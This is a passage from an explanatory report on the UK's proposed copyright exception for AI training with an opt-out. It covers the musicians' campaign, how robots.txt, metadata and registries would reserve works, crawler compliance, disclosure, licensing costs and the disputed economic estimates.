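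But famous musicians may well have the most money to lose. If AI companies paid for training by the size or popularity of a catalogue, a large share of the fees would go to the owners of famous songs. McCartney, who wrote "Yesterday", came close to acknowledging his own stake when he told the BBC that the money was going to someone and asked why that person shouldn't be "the guy who sat down and wrote Yesterday". The stars therefore had a financial interest in the outcome as well as a secure income, but neither determines whether they were right about the opt-out.

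John and McCartney answered that they were speaking for newcomers. John said the danger was to young artists, who "haven't got the resources" to fight big technology companies. This is a good argument against a system that relies on owners to reserve their rights and then check that developers have complied, because a record company can do both much more easily than an unsigned singer. Both men had some standing to make it. McCartney co-founded the Liverpool Institute for Performing Arts, a college for performers, as Prolific North's *Why Paul McCartney thinks ‘rip off’ AI could destroy creativity* noted. John said at the Billboard awards that supporting the next generation of British artists was "one of the major driving forces in my life".

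Some evidence suggests that newcomers agreed with John and McCartney. Some younger musicians signed the letters, including the singers Gia Ford in May and Beabadoobee in September. The Featured Artists Coalition, which represents performers, had a signatory on both. The consultation responses also suggest agreement. This evidence doesn't include a survey of young musicians, and John and McCartney didn't cite one.

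A larger problem is that the remedy they asked for might not prevent the harm they described. Both feared that AI-generated music would take work from young people, but a model trained entirely under licence could do that too. A new songwriter might refuse permission and still lose an advertising commission to a model trained on the catalogues of people who had agreed. The right to refuse would give her control over her songs, and perhaps a fee, but it wouldn't guarantee her a career.

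### What did their fame change?

The clearest effect was on publicity. Few people follow amendments to long bills like the Data Bill, but with McCartney and John involved, the story reached readers of MusicRadar, a site for musicians, and of Beatles fan sites. Newstalk ZB, a New Zealand radio station, also reported John's attack, along with Starmer's earlier remark that the government had to "get the balance right".

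Much of this coverage was about the insult. The BBC put "absolute losers" in its headline, as did Rolling Stone UK for Zemler's report on the interview, *Elton John calls UK government ‘absolute losers’ over AI copyright plans*. City AM, a London business newspaper, shortened it to "losers". None of these headlines mentioned disclosure, the issue the two Houses of Parliament were arguing about.

It's harder to find an effect on ministers. In January 2025 the government answered McCartney by saying it would act only once it was confident of delivering control and transparency for artists, "alongside appropriate access to data for AI innovators". In May its spokesperson said that any change would have to work for creators. That sounds a little more favourable to the musicians, but many other people were pressing the government at the time. Besley's *Elton John slams government as ‘losers’ over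 AI copyright row* reported that, after John's interview, the technology department repeated that it would not legislate until it had "a practical plan which delivers on each of our objectives".

John's "absolute losers" outburst also came too late to have started the government's shift on the opt-out. About a week before his interview, the BBC's coverage of the letter to Starmer cited a Guardian report that ministers were already reconsidering the opt-out after a backlash from creators. Ishiguro told the BBC that the government now appeared to accept that the opt-out was unlikely to be workable. The musicians' statements in January and February may have contributed to that shift.

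The stars had no visible success with MPs, the people they most needed to persuade. The May letter appealed to members of both Houses. The Lords passed Kidron's amendment by a majority of 147, but peers had already supported her earlier amendments in January, before either joint letter appeared. MPs rejected the new amendment two days later, by 297 votes to 168. Kidron thanked the "extraordinary list of signatories", so she evidently thought it helped her cause. The letter may have strengthened the resolve of the peers, who went on to defeat the government again, but no one can tell from the vote count how much was due to the letter and how much to Kidron's own arguments or the wider campaign.

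Some later accounts gave John and McCartney a leading role. In October 2026 a headline described the exception as one that "Britain Scrapped After Paul McCartney and Elton John Fought It" (IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026)). The sequence is accurate, but the headline also suggests that their opposition caused the decision, which it doesn't establish. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, instead stressed the "sheer depth and breadth" of creators' concerns. She said in ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview for a society that collects royalties for authors, that she found this striking and that the concerns had not come just from "star name critics" such as John and McCartney.

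## Why did creators say an opt-out would not give them control?

Creators who opposed the opt-out expected it to fail in practice. A songwriter could reserve her rights on her own website, but AI companies could copy the same song from somewhere else, and she would probably never find out. Many creators also thought she shouldn't have to opt out, because anyone who wants to copy a song ought to ask first.

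### Four ways to reserve a work

To keep crawlers out, website owners most often use robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. The owner puts a text file at the top level of the site. Each entry names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. Keeping GPTBot out of the whole site takes only two lines, one with the crawler's name and one with the word "Disallow" and a slash. But the file can't block a crawler. It works only if the crawler follows the convention, which means fetching the file first and then leaving the forbidden pages alone.

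Rights holders can also put a refusal in the metadata of a picture or sound file, the descriptive information stored in the file, such as its title and owner's name. The refusal stays with the file as it moves from site to site, unless someone removes it.

A registry is a central list of works whose owners have opted out of AI training. Developers would check their training material against it, so an opt-out could apply to copies they had already collected. But somebody has to build and run the list. The European Commission was still studying whether such a registry was feasible when the UK government reported on these tools in March 2026.

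Finally, a website's owner can refuse AI training in the site's terms of use. But Option 3, the government's opt-out exception, required reservations for online works to be machine-readable, and it was unclear whether a sentence in ordinary English would count. Some respondents to the consultation asked ministers to explore whether the words "all rights reserved" might count as machine-readable as software improved.

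### One song, four copies

A month before the consultation opened, Newton-Rex (2024) argued in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that rights holders could only ever opt out some copies of a work, not the work itself. A robots.txt file covers a whole site or a section of it, and only the site's owner can change it. Rasin (2025), a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, gave the example of an artist who blocks crawlers from her own website but also posts her pictures on Instagram.

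Suppose a songwriter writes a song and keeps the copyright in its words and tune. A singer records it for a label, which owns the recording. Copies soon appear in four places online.

The label has put the recording on its website and controls that site's robots.txt file. If the label blocks AI crawlers, those that obey the file will also skip the songwriter's words and tune. However, some respondents to the consultation warned that an opt-out's status might be unclear if only one of several collaborators had made it. If the label allows the crawlers, she can only ask it to block them.

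A streaming service offers the same recording to subscribers. The label may have included an opt-out in the metadata it supplied, but the songwriter has to trust the label to add it and the service to keep it. Rights holders argued that paying to listen shouldn't count as lawful access for training. Under that rule, the exception would not have covered this copy.

When a song's lyrics are on a lyrics site, the site's owner can block crawlers or tag the page, but the songwriter can't. If a reader pastes the lyrics into a forum, the tag is lost.

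If fans upload a concert recording and a cover of a songwriter's song to a video platform, neither file carries her reservation of rights because she didn't make them, and she can't edit the platform's robots.txt. She could ask the platform to remove the videos, but she would have to find them first, and she may want to keep the audience they bring.

So the songwriter can't reserve any of these copies herself. The government's plan might still have protected her in some cases, because the exception covered only works that a developer had lawful access to. Many rights holders thought this clearly ruled out pirated copies, but other respondents called the term "lawful access" ambiguous. A developer also can't easily tell whether a lyrics site has a licence.

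A registry could in principle cover all four places with one entry. The Alliance for IP wanted reservations to work like this and to apply "irrespective of when, where and how" anyone copied the work. Many AI developers instead wanted a signal that a crawler could read when it collected a page. A registry would also need software that could recognise the song. The BPI, the record labels' trade body, recommended automatic content recognition, which online platforms already use to find infringing uploads. Newton-Rex thought it too unreliable because it would miss bootleg concert recordings, screenshots of lyrics and songs inside other recordings. Both may be right, since the software could probably identify a label's recording and still miss a fan's cover version.

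Platforms and users often delete metadata. Music companies told the government that ownership details can be lost each time someone dubs a song into a video. Creators would have little reason to put an opt-out in their metadata if it disappeared on the first upload.

### How many people would opt out?

Even where creators can reserve their rights, many don't. Newton-Rex has put his own music on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Facebook, Spotify and elsewhere, and said that reserving the rights to all of it would take a lot of time, if he could do it at all. Website owners who use robots.txt to block some companies and allow others must also keep up with new crawlers, because the file lists crawlers by name.

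Newton-Rex concluded that most people don't realise they can opt out. He cited figures from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for their owners. In July 2024, 16 per cent of the 100 most visited sites on its network were blocking AI crawlers, but only 3 per cent of the top million were. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10 per cent did so. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 per cent said AI companies should have to ask permission.

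That is only one possible explanation. Some AudioSparx members may have stayed in because they liked the deal, and many of the million websites belong to shops and other businesses that may not mind crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that a little under 60 per cent of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with below 10 per cent of the top retailers. But even among news publishers, who have lawyers, technical staff and a strong interest in the matter, a large minority had not blocked them. If the government had treated silence as permission, that permission would have covered many works whose owners had never considered the question.

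### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it depends heavily on the company. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested compliance at Duke University in the United States. Every two weeks, they changed the robots.txt file on one of the university's busier websites, moving from almost no restrictions to a complete ban on all but eight crawlers, most of them search-related. They measured the share of each crawler's requests that followed the rules.

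Under the full ban, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which both collect training material, requested only the robots.txt file. But about 97 per cent of requests from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, broke the ban, as did about 80 per cent of those from PerplexityBot, an AI search company's crawler. Neither company had promised to comply. Apple had promised to, but only 4 per cent of Applebot's requests complied. Under a milder robots.txt file that left one section of the site open, only about 30 per cent of GPTBot's requests complied.

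The study covered one website over a few weeks, and its results for individual companies include only bots that identified themselves. Kim and colleagues found signs that some bots were posing as better-known ones, so Apple may not be responsible for all the activity attributed to Applebot. The good results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot under the full ban are consistent with earlier research, cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), that found the major AI crawlers generally respect the file.

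Figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, look worse. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. The figure was 30 per cent by the last quarter, according to the trade publication Digiday. TollBit profits when publishers worry about bots, but the bigger problem is that its totals don't separate training from other uses. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot may fetch a web page to answer it. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to such visits because a person asked for them. Perplexity agrees, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15 per cent of the page-fetching bots TollBit identified on European sites in the first half of 2026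 reached forbidden pages. These visits aren't evidence about training crawlers, but they matter to publishers, and the government expected its exception to cover this kind of copying too.

Under Option 3, compliance would no longer have been voluntary for companies copying in Britain, because a developer that ignored a valid reservation would have lost the protection of the exception and infringed copyright. This answers much of the objection for well-known companies, but less of it for scrapers that hide their identity. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers imitated human readers and switched internet addresses to avoid detection. The law also would not have applied to copying abroad, where the large AI firms said they trained their models.

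### Refusing training and staying in search results

News publishers feared that blocking AI companies would also make their sites harder to find. Newton-Rex claimed that anyone who opted out of training would "opt out of being findable on the internet". This was an overstatement, because OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so a site can block one and allow the other. Google also had a separate control, Google-Extended, for training outside its search engine.

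But Google's search engine itself now writes summaries of what it finds, and publishers couldn't easily refuse that use without giving up ordinary search results. They had reason to refuse, because the summaries may draw readers away from their sites. When the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, people clicked on a normal search result in 8 per cent of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to those without one. *terms.txt* (2026) describes this comparison, which doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference.

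The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, took up the publishers' complaint. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI features in search and from the training of its AI models. Google may not demote publishers in ordinary search results for doing so. The CMA gave the company nine months to make all the changes. The publishers' complaint was therefore justified, but a regulator could tackle it without abandoning the opt-out.

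Other drawbacks of refusing may be harder to remove. Academics at the American business schools Rutgers and Wharton estimated that a news publisher's weekly traffic fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks of blocking the crawlers, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that, from 15 September, customers who chose to block training would also block Googlebot and Microsoft's BingBot unless they changed their settings, because those crawlers gather pages for both search and training. A small publisher that meant only to refuse AI training could therefore disappear from Google's search results.

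### Works that developers have already used

An opt-out can keep a song out of the next training run, but it doesn't affect models already trained on that song. The developer can't isolate the changes that one song made to a model's vast number of parameters. The Copyright Alliance, an American rights holders' group, makes this a central objection in *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don’t Work*.

Newton-Rex added that models stay in use for a long time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023 and was still offering it in November 2024. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it. Developers also train new models on text and images that older models produced, so a song might go on influencing AI systems after its owner had opted out. He believed no developer had ever retrained its models from scratch in response to a new opt-out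 scheme.

Developers accepted that late refusals were a problem. OpenAI told the government that if owners could reserve their rights at any time, each new training run would need another legal review, followed by removals and retraining. OpenAI and other developers wanted a reservation to count only if it was in place when they collected the work. BILETA, an association of technology law academics, argued that an owner who must refuse before mining has lost copyright's usual protection, which requires the user to get permission, and that refusing afterwards isn't technically workable.

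Under a strict licensing rule, a songwriter who had never heard of AI training would keep her rights, whereas under Option 3 a developer could lawfully use her song until she found out and objected. Neither rule would remove old songs from existing models.

### Who could check?

Rights holders who reserved their works would still have depended on developers to disclose what they had used. It is seldom possible to tell from a finished model what it was trained on, and few songwriters could afford to find out in court. More than 90 per cent of those who answered the consultation's question about disclosure thought developers should disclose their sources, and the creative industries generally wanted this whether or not the government changed the copyright exceptions.

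Creators and developers disagreed about how much detail developers should have to disclose. The News Media Association asked for file names and the name of the publisher each item came from. Other respondents suggested a public list of datasets and a right to ask a developer about a particular work, much as people can already ask a company what personal data it holds on them. The songwriter in the example would need the right to ask, because she might learn from a public list that a developer had used a huge copy of the web, but not whether her song was in it.

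AI companies accepted that they should be more open, but they wanted to disclose only general descriptions and to set the rules themselves. They told the government that a single item can contain several works with different owners, that much online material has no reliable ownership details, and that they don't use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition warned that automated lists would contain mistakes and that young firms couldn't spare people to correct them. The creative industries were not entirely united on disclosure, because Ukie, the trade body for video games, worried about trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. But Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, said that documenting data was not an undue burden for anyone with suitable tools.

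Cost is a convincing objection to a public list of every work, which could run to billions of entries, but a less convincing one to a duty to search the training data for one song when its owner asks. The objection also undermines the case for the opt-out, because a developer can't honour a registry entry if it can't tell which works it holds.

Foreign laws require less disclosure than British creators wanted. Under EU rules that took effect in August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary that names their main public datasets and their crawlers, but they need not name individual works. The rules apply to any model on sale in the EU, wherever it was trained, so British creators can make some use of the summaries. California has required a "high-level summary of datasets" since January 2026.

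In March 2026 the UK government agreed that more openness would help rights holders. It proposed to develop best practice with industry and other experts and to keep monitoring foreign laws. This proposal fell well short of the legal duty that peers had tried to add to the Data Bill.

### Should companies have to ask first?

Some opponents would have rejected even an opt-out that worked perfectly. UK Music told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". At the Westminster rally in May 2025, the record producer Giles Martin, who had worked with Paul McCartney on *Now and Then*, compared the plan to saying "you can burgle my house unless I ask you not to". The comparison appears in Newsio's *Giles Martin on AI plans* (2025), which repeats his interview with Sky News.

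Martin's comparison is fair in one respect, because authors don't have to register a book to own the copyright, just as householders don't have to put up a notice telling burglars to keep out. But copyright law, unlike the law against burglary, lets some people use a work without asking. Critics may quote from a novel, and teachers and librarians may make some copies. Rights holders can't opt out of the existing exception for non-commercial research, so it gives them less control than Option 3 would have done.

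The better argument is that exceptions have to be narrow. International treaties allow them only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council argued that Option 3 failed every part of this test. An exception for commercial training on almost anything online does look too broad to be a special case, and free copying is harder to call harmless when some companies are paying for licences. However, the EU is bound by the same treaties and adopted a very similar exception.

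British law already has an opt-out system, called extended collective licensing. Ministers can authorise a licensing body to sell licences that include the works of people who never joined it, unless those people opt out. No such scheme was operating in March 2026. These licences bring in fees, whereas Option 3 would have treated an owner's silence as consent to free use. Creators probably objected more to the free use than to the opt-out itself.

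The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, took the government's side. Its paper *Rebooting Copyright* called the proposal "a good start" and compared fears about AI with earlier alarm over the printing press and music streaming. That history is a reason to expect art to survive AI, but it has less bearing on whether companies should need permission to copy, since Parliament passed the first copyright act nearly three centuries after the invention of printing.

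### Could better tools have saved the plan?

Ministers replied to the practical objections that industry and government could improve the tools, and they had promised not to introduce the exception until a workable system existed. AI developers mostly favoured building on robots.txt. Google said site owners had told it that they understood the file and could use it properly, and Meta supported it as a familiar standard. Robots.txt suited developers because their crawlers already read it, but it does not help songwriters whose work is on other people's websites.

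The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a more flexible version. It would let an owner refuse all training crawlers at once, without knowing their names, and still admit search engines. By March 2026 its members had not agreed how to treat AI systems that look up pages to answer questions.

Supporters of the opt-out could also cite the EU, which has had one in its law since 2019. The EU's code of practice for AI developers commits signatories to obey robots.txt and to look for refusals in metadata. RELX, a large publisher of academic journals, thought an opt-out "with the right safeguards" could bring the two sides closer. But almost seven years after the EU adopted its opt-out, the European Commission was still consulting on how copyright owners should reserve their rights. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *AI and Media Companies Find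 Rare Agreement on TDM Opt-Outs* reported that the AI and media industries both acknowledged there was no technically feasible way to enforce such refusals for publicly accessible online material.

The UK government came to a similar view in March 2026, finding that the tools did not meet all rights holders' needs and that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether technology could make the opt-out work. Companies with opposing interests were struggling to agree on standards. Any standard would also depend on social media sites, streaming services and other platforms to preserve creators' opt-outs. Individuals and small firms, both creators and AI developers, had the least time and knowledge to keep up.

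The government decided to leave developing the tools mainly to the market, encourage best practice and keep reviewing whether regulation was needed. It expected rights holders to keep using the tools even without a new exception, because a publisher that wants to sell access to its articles must be able to block crawlers whose operators haven't paid.

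## How much income was at stake, and what would licensing cost AI developers?

Nobody has produced a reliable figure for what British creators stood to lose, or for what licences would have cost AI developers. This is partly because campaigners often combined two losses: the fees developers don't pay when they train models on creators' work, and the paid work creators lose when customers use AI instead of hiring them. The opt-out would have directly affected the fees but could have done little about the lost work.

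### Unpaid fees and lost work

Suppose an illustrator has 300 book covers online, and a developer trains an image generator on them without a licence. She loses whatever the developer would have paid her. A year later, a small publisher that used to pay her £800 a cover generates one instead. She would have lost that £800 even if the developer had licensed her work or trained only on other people's covers.

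Option 3 would have let a developer in Britain use an artist's covers for free until she reserved her rights. But the right to charge is worth little to her if nobody needs her particular covers, and more to the owner of a specialist archive. The UK government noted in its March 2026 impact assessment that generic images may have little value to a developer that can get alternatives for free.

The opt-out could have protected her commissions only indirectly. If enough illustrators withheld their work, image generators might become worse or more expensive, and some publishers might go back to hiring people. But Option 3 put no copyright conditions on models trained abroad, so a developer could have trained a model in America and sold it in Britain. The government therefore thought Options 2 and 3 might make especially little difference to whether AI replaced human workers. It called the effect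 of UK copyright law on such replacement "highly uncertain" under any option.

Campaigners had a reason to link the two losses, since it seems particularly unfair for an illustrator to lose a job to software that a company built with her own pictures. That is a good argument for paying her, but it doesn't show how much of her lost income a licence fee would replace.

### What creators reported

Much of the survey evidence came from creators' own organisations. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a report by Rachel Drury, which the Association of Illustrators and four similar bodies launched in January 2026. It draws on evidence from more than 10,000 people in music, writing, photography, art and performance. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World?*, a web post about a roundtable on it, the report's main findings were that 99 per cent of creators said their work had been scraped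 without consent and that generative AI put one in three creative jobs at risk.

The 99 per cent figure measures only what creators believe, because they seldom have any way of finding out whether their work has been used for AI training. When a collecting society for artists asked, only 22 per cent could say that theirs had been, and 63 per cent were unsure. The UK government cites both surveys in its impact assessment but doesn't compare them. People whom AI has already hurt are also probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Some of the arithmetic is unreliable too. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* reports that photographers' income fell by 142 per cent in a year, which would be more than their entire income.

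The Institute for the Future of Work and Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre, research bodies with no licences to sell, surveyed novelists. Lacy reports in *(Still) Waiting for Clear Paths Forward* that 39 per cent said AI had already reduced their income, and 51 per cent expected it to replace them. These answers are more useful than answers to a general question about scraping because the novelists were describing their own earnings. But they don't show how much money each writer lost, or whether the cause was unpaid training or competition from AI. Novelists often live partly on other writing, such as advertising copy, which AI can produce more easily than a novel.

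For musicians it's even harder to isolate the effect of AI, because streaming had been changing their earnings since the 2000s. Ruth Towse, an economist who has long studied music royalties, attributes streaming's effect on artists largely to the industry's contracts. Record labels had required artists to hand over all their rights, so the labels negotiated with the streaming services. In *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*, she adds that authors' and performers' incomes have fallen in the last few years, "possibly" because of AI.

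Towse cites a recent survey in which people in the creative industries said just under 20 per cent of their revenue already came from generative AI, and that they expected this share to more than double within ten years. But the official definition of these industries includes software companies, which use AI far more than artists do. In December 2025, 56 per cent of businesses in the software group said they used it, compared with 12 per cent in music, performing and visual arts.

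### A forecast for music and film

The best-known forecast came from CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for authors and composers. CISAC, which represents more than 5 million creators, commissioned it from the consultancy PMP Strategy. The *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* estimated how large the market for AI-generated music and video would be in 2028, and how much of creators' existing revenue that market might "cannibalise".

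The results appeared on 4 December 2024, less than two weeks before the government's consultation. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) projects that by 2028 creators would be at risk of losing 24 per cent of their revenue in music and 21 per cent in film and television. The market for AI-generated content in these fields would grow from €3 billion to €64 billion. TVNews4U, an Indian trade site, gives the total loss over five years as €22 billion, including €10 billion in music.

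These figures are worldwide and depend on how quickly audiences and companies adopt AI-generated work. CISAC also stood to benefit from a large estimate because its members sell licences. More importantly, the forecast is mainly about competition from AI-generated work. *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, a release from the German collecting society GEMA, attributes the loss to AI's "substitutional impact on human-made works". A songwriter who quoted the 24 per cent against the opt-out was using a forecast of lost work to oppose a rule about training. Much of that loss could happen under any of the four options, including Option 1.

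### Why the size of the sector is not the loss

Campaigners and ministers regularly quoted the creative industries' total contribution to the economy (gross value added), which was about £124 billion in 2023. The latest figure at the time of the government's March 2026 statement was £146 billion, for 2024. The British Copyright Council cited a similar total in *UK Government launches copyright artificial intelligence consultation* and warned that the plan "risks devaluing the sector".

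The £146 billion total overstates what was at risk. IT, software and computer services, a group that includes AI developers, contributed £62 billion of it. The rest includes architects, advertising agencies and museums. Publishing accounts for only about 9 per cent of the total, and music, performing and visual arts together for another 9 per cent. Even a very damaging copyright exception would leave most of this activity in place, because people would still buy theatre tickets and commission buildings.

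Narrower estimates disagree. One, a government table that Towse reproduces, puts the value "exposed" to AI at £27 billion in 2025 and £34.2 billion in 2030, or 22 per cent of the sector's projected total. Publishing is the most exposed industry, at 65 per cent. Music and performing arts are only 9 per cent exposed, perhaps because this group includes a lot of live performance. The table combines unauthorised training with competition from AI, and exposed income isn't necessarily lost.

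The Centre for British Progress, the think tank whose co-founder had criticised the musicians' letter to Starmer, made a much lower estimate. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the centre-right think tank Onward, reports the Centre's estimate that only £8.3 billion of the creative sector was plausibly at risk from AI companies training on the open web. That figure is closer to what the consultation asked about, because it leaves out some of the harm that copyright law couldn't prevent. But both estimates came from parties to the dispute, since the Centre opposes compulsory licensing and CISAC represents licence sellers.

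### What were AI companies paying?

Some AI companies were already buying licences. Researchers at CREATe, the Glasgow copyright centre, found reports of about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the seller's parent company was British. The UK government, which reports the count, included the Financial Times despite its Japanese owner. The only buyers were four American companies, so the deals brought money into Britain, but sellers had few customers to choose from.

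Most prices in AI licensing deals are secret, but HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft reportedly paid authors $2,500 for each book they allowed into AI training. Hundreds of authors agreed. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis expected about $75 million from AI deals in 2024, but some of its authors complained that nobody had consulted them or offered them a share. The Council of Music Makers, which speaks for musicians and songwriters, wanted companies to get "explicit, specific and meaningful" consent from creators rather than rely on general wording in old contracts.

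Most of the deals covered material that developers couldn't simply copy from the web, such as private archives. The owner of more open material can also create a market for it. Reddit, a discussion site, had let crawlers copy its pages, but then required permission and sold access to OpenAI and Google. It still takes action against scrapers that haven't paid. Reddit could do this because it controls its site and its discussions are hard to replace, whereas an illustrator whose work is on other people's sites has neither advantage.

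Collective licences might help individuals by letting a developer pay one body for thousands of people's works. The Copyright Licensing Agency already sells licences for other uses and passes the money on to specialist societies. Tom West, chief executive of Publishers' Licensing Services, said in March 2026 that his organisation was developing new collective licences for AI. Private companies had entered the business too, including Cloudflare, which was introducing a system for charging crawlers for each visit to a site. But Towse found no established licensing system that covered a whole sector and could pay British creators.

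### How much would licensing cost developers?

In 2024, global revenue from AI training datasets was £2.2 billion, equal to about 1 per cent of the £197 billion invested in AI worldwide, according to the UK government. Most of the cost of training went on researchers, hardware and energy. Data's share was low partly because developers had used so much material without paying for it.

The HarperCollins price of $2,500 a book for authors gives a rough idea of what licensing might cost. At that rate, licensing all of the roughly 7.5 million books in LibGen, the pirate library, would cost almost $19 billion, not counting the publishers' share. That is about 7 or 8 per cent of the world's AI investment in 2024. The real cost would probably be lower, because a developer could leave out duplicates and books it didn't need, and a bulk buyer would expect a discount. The largest companies could afford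 such a sum over several years. A British start-up that wanted only 10,000 books would owe authors $25 million, which might be more than it had raised.

AI developers could find it harder to locate copyright owners than to pay them, because the web contains billions of posts, pictures and comments, many by people who belong to no collecting society and left no contact details. The Onward paper argued that nobody could get permission on this scale, and that competition between AI companies and the low value of any single work would keep payments small. CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, argued in *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) that stricter rules might not raise total licensing income.

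The campaigners replied that licensing already worked and could grow. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association said publishers had been licensing material for AI "for years". This is convincing for books, journals and recorded music, where firms and societies already handle rights in bulk, but less so for the open web. Parliament could have required licences for books without deciding what a developer should do about an anonymous forum post, but Option 1 applied the same rule to both.

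### Would AI training move abroad?

The AI industry's main economic argument was that strict copyright law would drive business out of Britain. The technology trade body techUK (2025) thought that AI development would continue without a compromise, but that innovation might move to countries with clearer rules. It expected a broad copyright exception to give Britain the greatest competitive advantage, but supported the government's search for a compromise. OpenAI also told the government that innovation and investment required a broad exception. A year later, techUK (2026) was still asking for clearer rules, and now mentioned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job.

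Fine-tuning mattered because the largest models were already being trained outside Britain. The UK government knew of no company training a frontier model (one of the most capable) in a British data centre. British companies produced about 11 per cent of the world's "notable" AI models in 2010–14, 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Copyright may have contributed to this decline, since newer models need much more data. But the law didn't get stricter over this period, and in 2014 Parliament added an exception for research. Computing power and energy costs may explain much of the decline.

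Britain could also have a share of the AI industry, including jobs, without hosting the training. Google DeepMind develops leading models from London but trains them in other countries. The government valued this kind of frontier development work at about £2 billion in 2024, out of £12 billion for the whole AI sector. A company might still prefer to keep its researchers and its computers in the same country.

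CCIA commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to estimate the investment at stake by comparing two scenarios for 2025, one with a commercial exception and one without. CCIA's *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025) assumes that under the exception Britain would have kept its historical share of global AI investment, which is much of what CCIA needed to prove. The study put investment in that scenario at £3.2 billion a year, according to Advanced Television's *Copyright, AI regulation important to UK investment* (2025). It also drew on a poll of 500 developers, investors and others in British AI, many of whom would benefit from free training data.

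Another survey suggests that copyright isn't the main reason companies leave. About one in three British AI start-ups said they were considering moving. More than 25 per cent cited better funding and access to a larger market, while just over 10 per cent mentioned regulation of any kind. Onward called copyright perhaps the "gravest present danger" to British AI, but it also listed restrictive planning rules and the highest industrial electricity prices in the developed world among the country's problems.

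Campaigners' second answer to the threat that developers would move abroad was to apply British copyright rules to every model on sale in Britain. That would remove the advantage of training abroad but give companies a reason to leave the British market. Onward argued that it would breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, because a country's copyright law applies only within its borders.

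### The £220 billion and £182 billion estimates

The largest figure in the dispute came from the research company Public First, which Microsoft had asked to study text and data mining in Britain. Public First surveyed about 1,000 businesses and modelled how much AI could help with different tasks in each industry. It estimated that AI would add £510 billion to annual GDP by 2035 under a broad exception with no opt-out, but £290 billion if the law required licences for all copyright content. The difference is £220 billion, about the size of Scotland's economy.

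Public First built pessimistic assumptions into the licensing scenario. It assumed that British firms would get new AI models later than firms in the EU, and would have almost no outside data for commercial mining unless they had negotiated access in advance. It also assumed that ordinary chatbot use would suffer, because rights holders could more easily object when a chatbot looked up or analysed their pages. Much of the loss therefore comes from businesses using worse AI tools, and comparatively little from companies training fewer models in Britain.

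In the model, an opt-out with transparency rules, close to the government's own plan (Option 3), cost £60 billion compared with the broad exception. That was £160 billion less than the £220 billion cost of compulsory licensing. Public First left any growth in licensing income out of the model. It expected that income to rise as the rules tightened, but thought the increase was unlikely to make up the loss.

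UK Day One, a think tank, produced smaller estimates. It estimated that a broad exception would bring gains of £22.16 billion over five years, £56.73 billion over ten and £131.61 billion over twenty, as quoted by techUK. It also put the cost of a licensing-only system at up to £182 billion over twenty years. The gap between its best and worst cases is about £314 billion, or an average of £16 billion a year, while Public First's gap is £220 billion in 2035 alone. Gains from AI should grow over time, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. The Centre for British Progress warned that Britain could lose £106 billion to £175 billion by 2035 if it missed out on the benefits of AI.

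The News Media Association, the Publishers Association and Publishers' Licensing Services paid the consultants Oliver & Ohlbaum for a rebuttal of the studies by Public First, CCIA and the Centre for British Progress. The consultants concluded that none of the three studies had shown that a broad exception would bring net growth. They said all three treated copyright as the main obstacle to AI while neglecting skills, computing power, energy and land, and ignored the licensing market and any harm to creative firms. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association called the studies' claims "fantasy economics" in its press release, *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate …* (2026).

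The criticism about obstacles is the strongest, and official statistics support it. Only about 1 per cent of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright risks were stopping or delaying their use of AI. Public First found that 39 per cent of firms using specialised mining tools saw legal risks as a barrier, but its question wasn't limited to copyright. It's hard to see how a problem that so few firms report could remove 43 per cent of AI's benefit, unless strict licensing made AI tools much worse than they are now. That could happen if developers withdrew their models from Britain, but this is an assumption of the forecast, not a finding.

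The rebuttal also went too far in places. The Centre for British Progress had at least estimated how much of the creative sector was at risk, even if £8.3 billion is too low. The campaigners' consultants did not review UK Day One's figures, though their point about other obstacles applies to those figures too. A forecast's weakness also doesn't show that licensing would be cheap. AI firms had no good estimate of the harm from licensing, nor did campaigners have one of what an exception would cost creators.

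### Libraries and researchers

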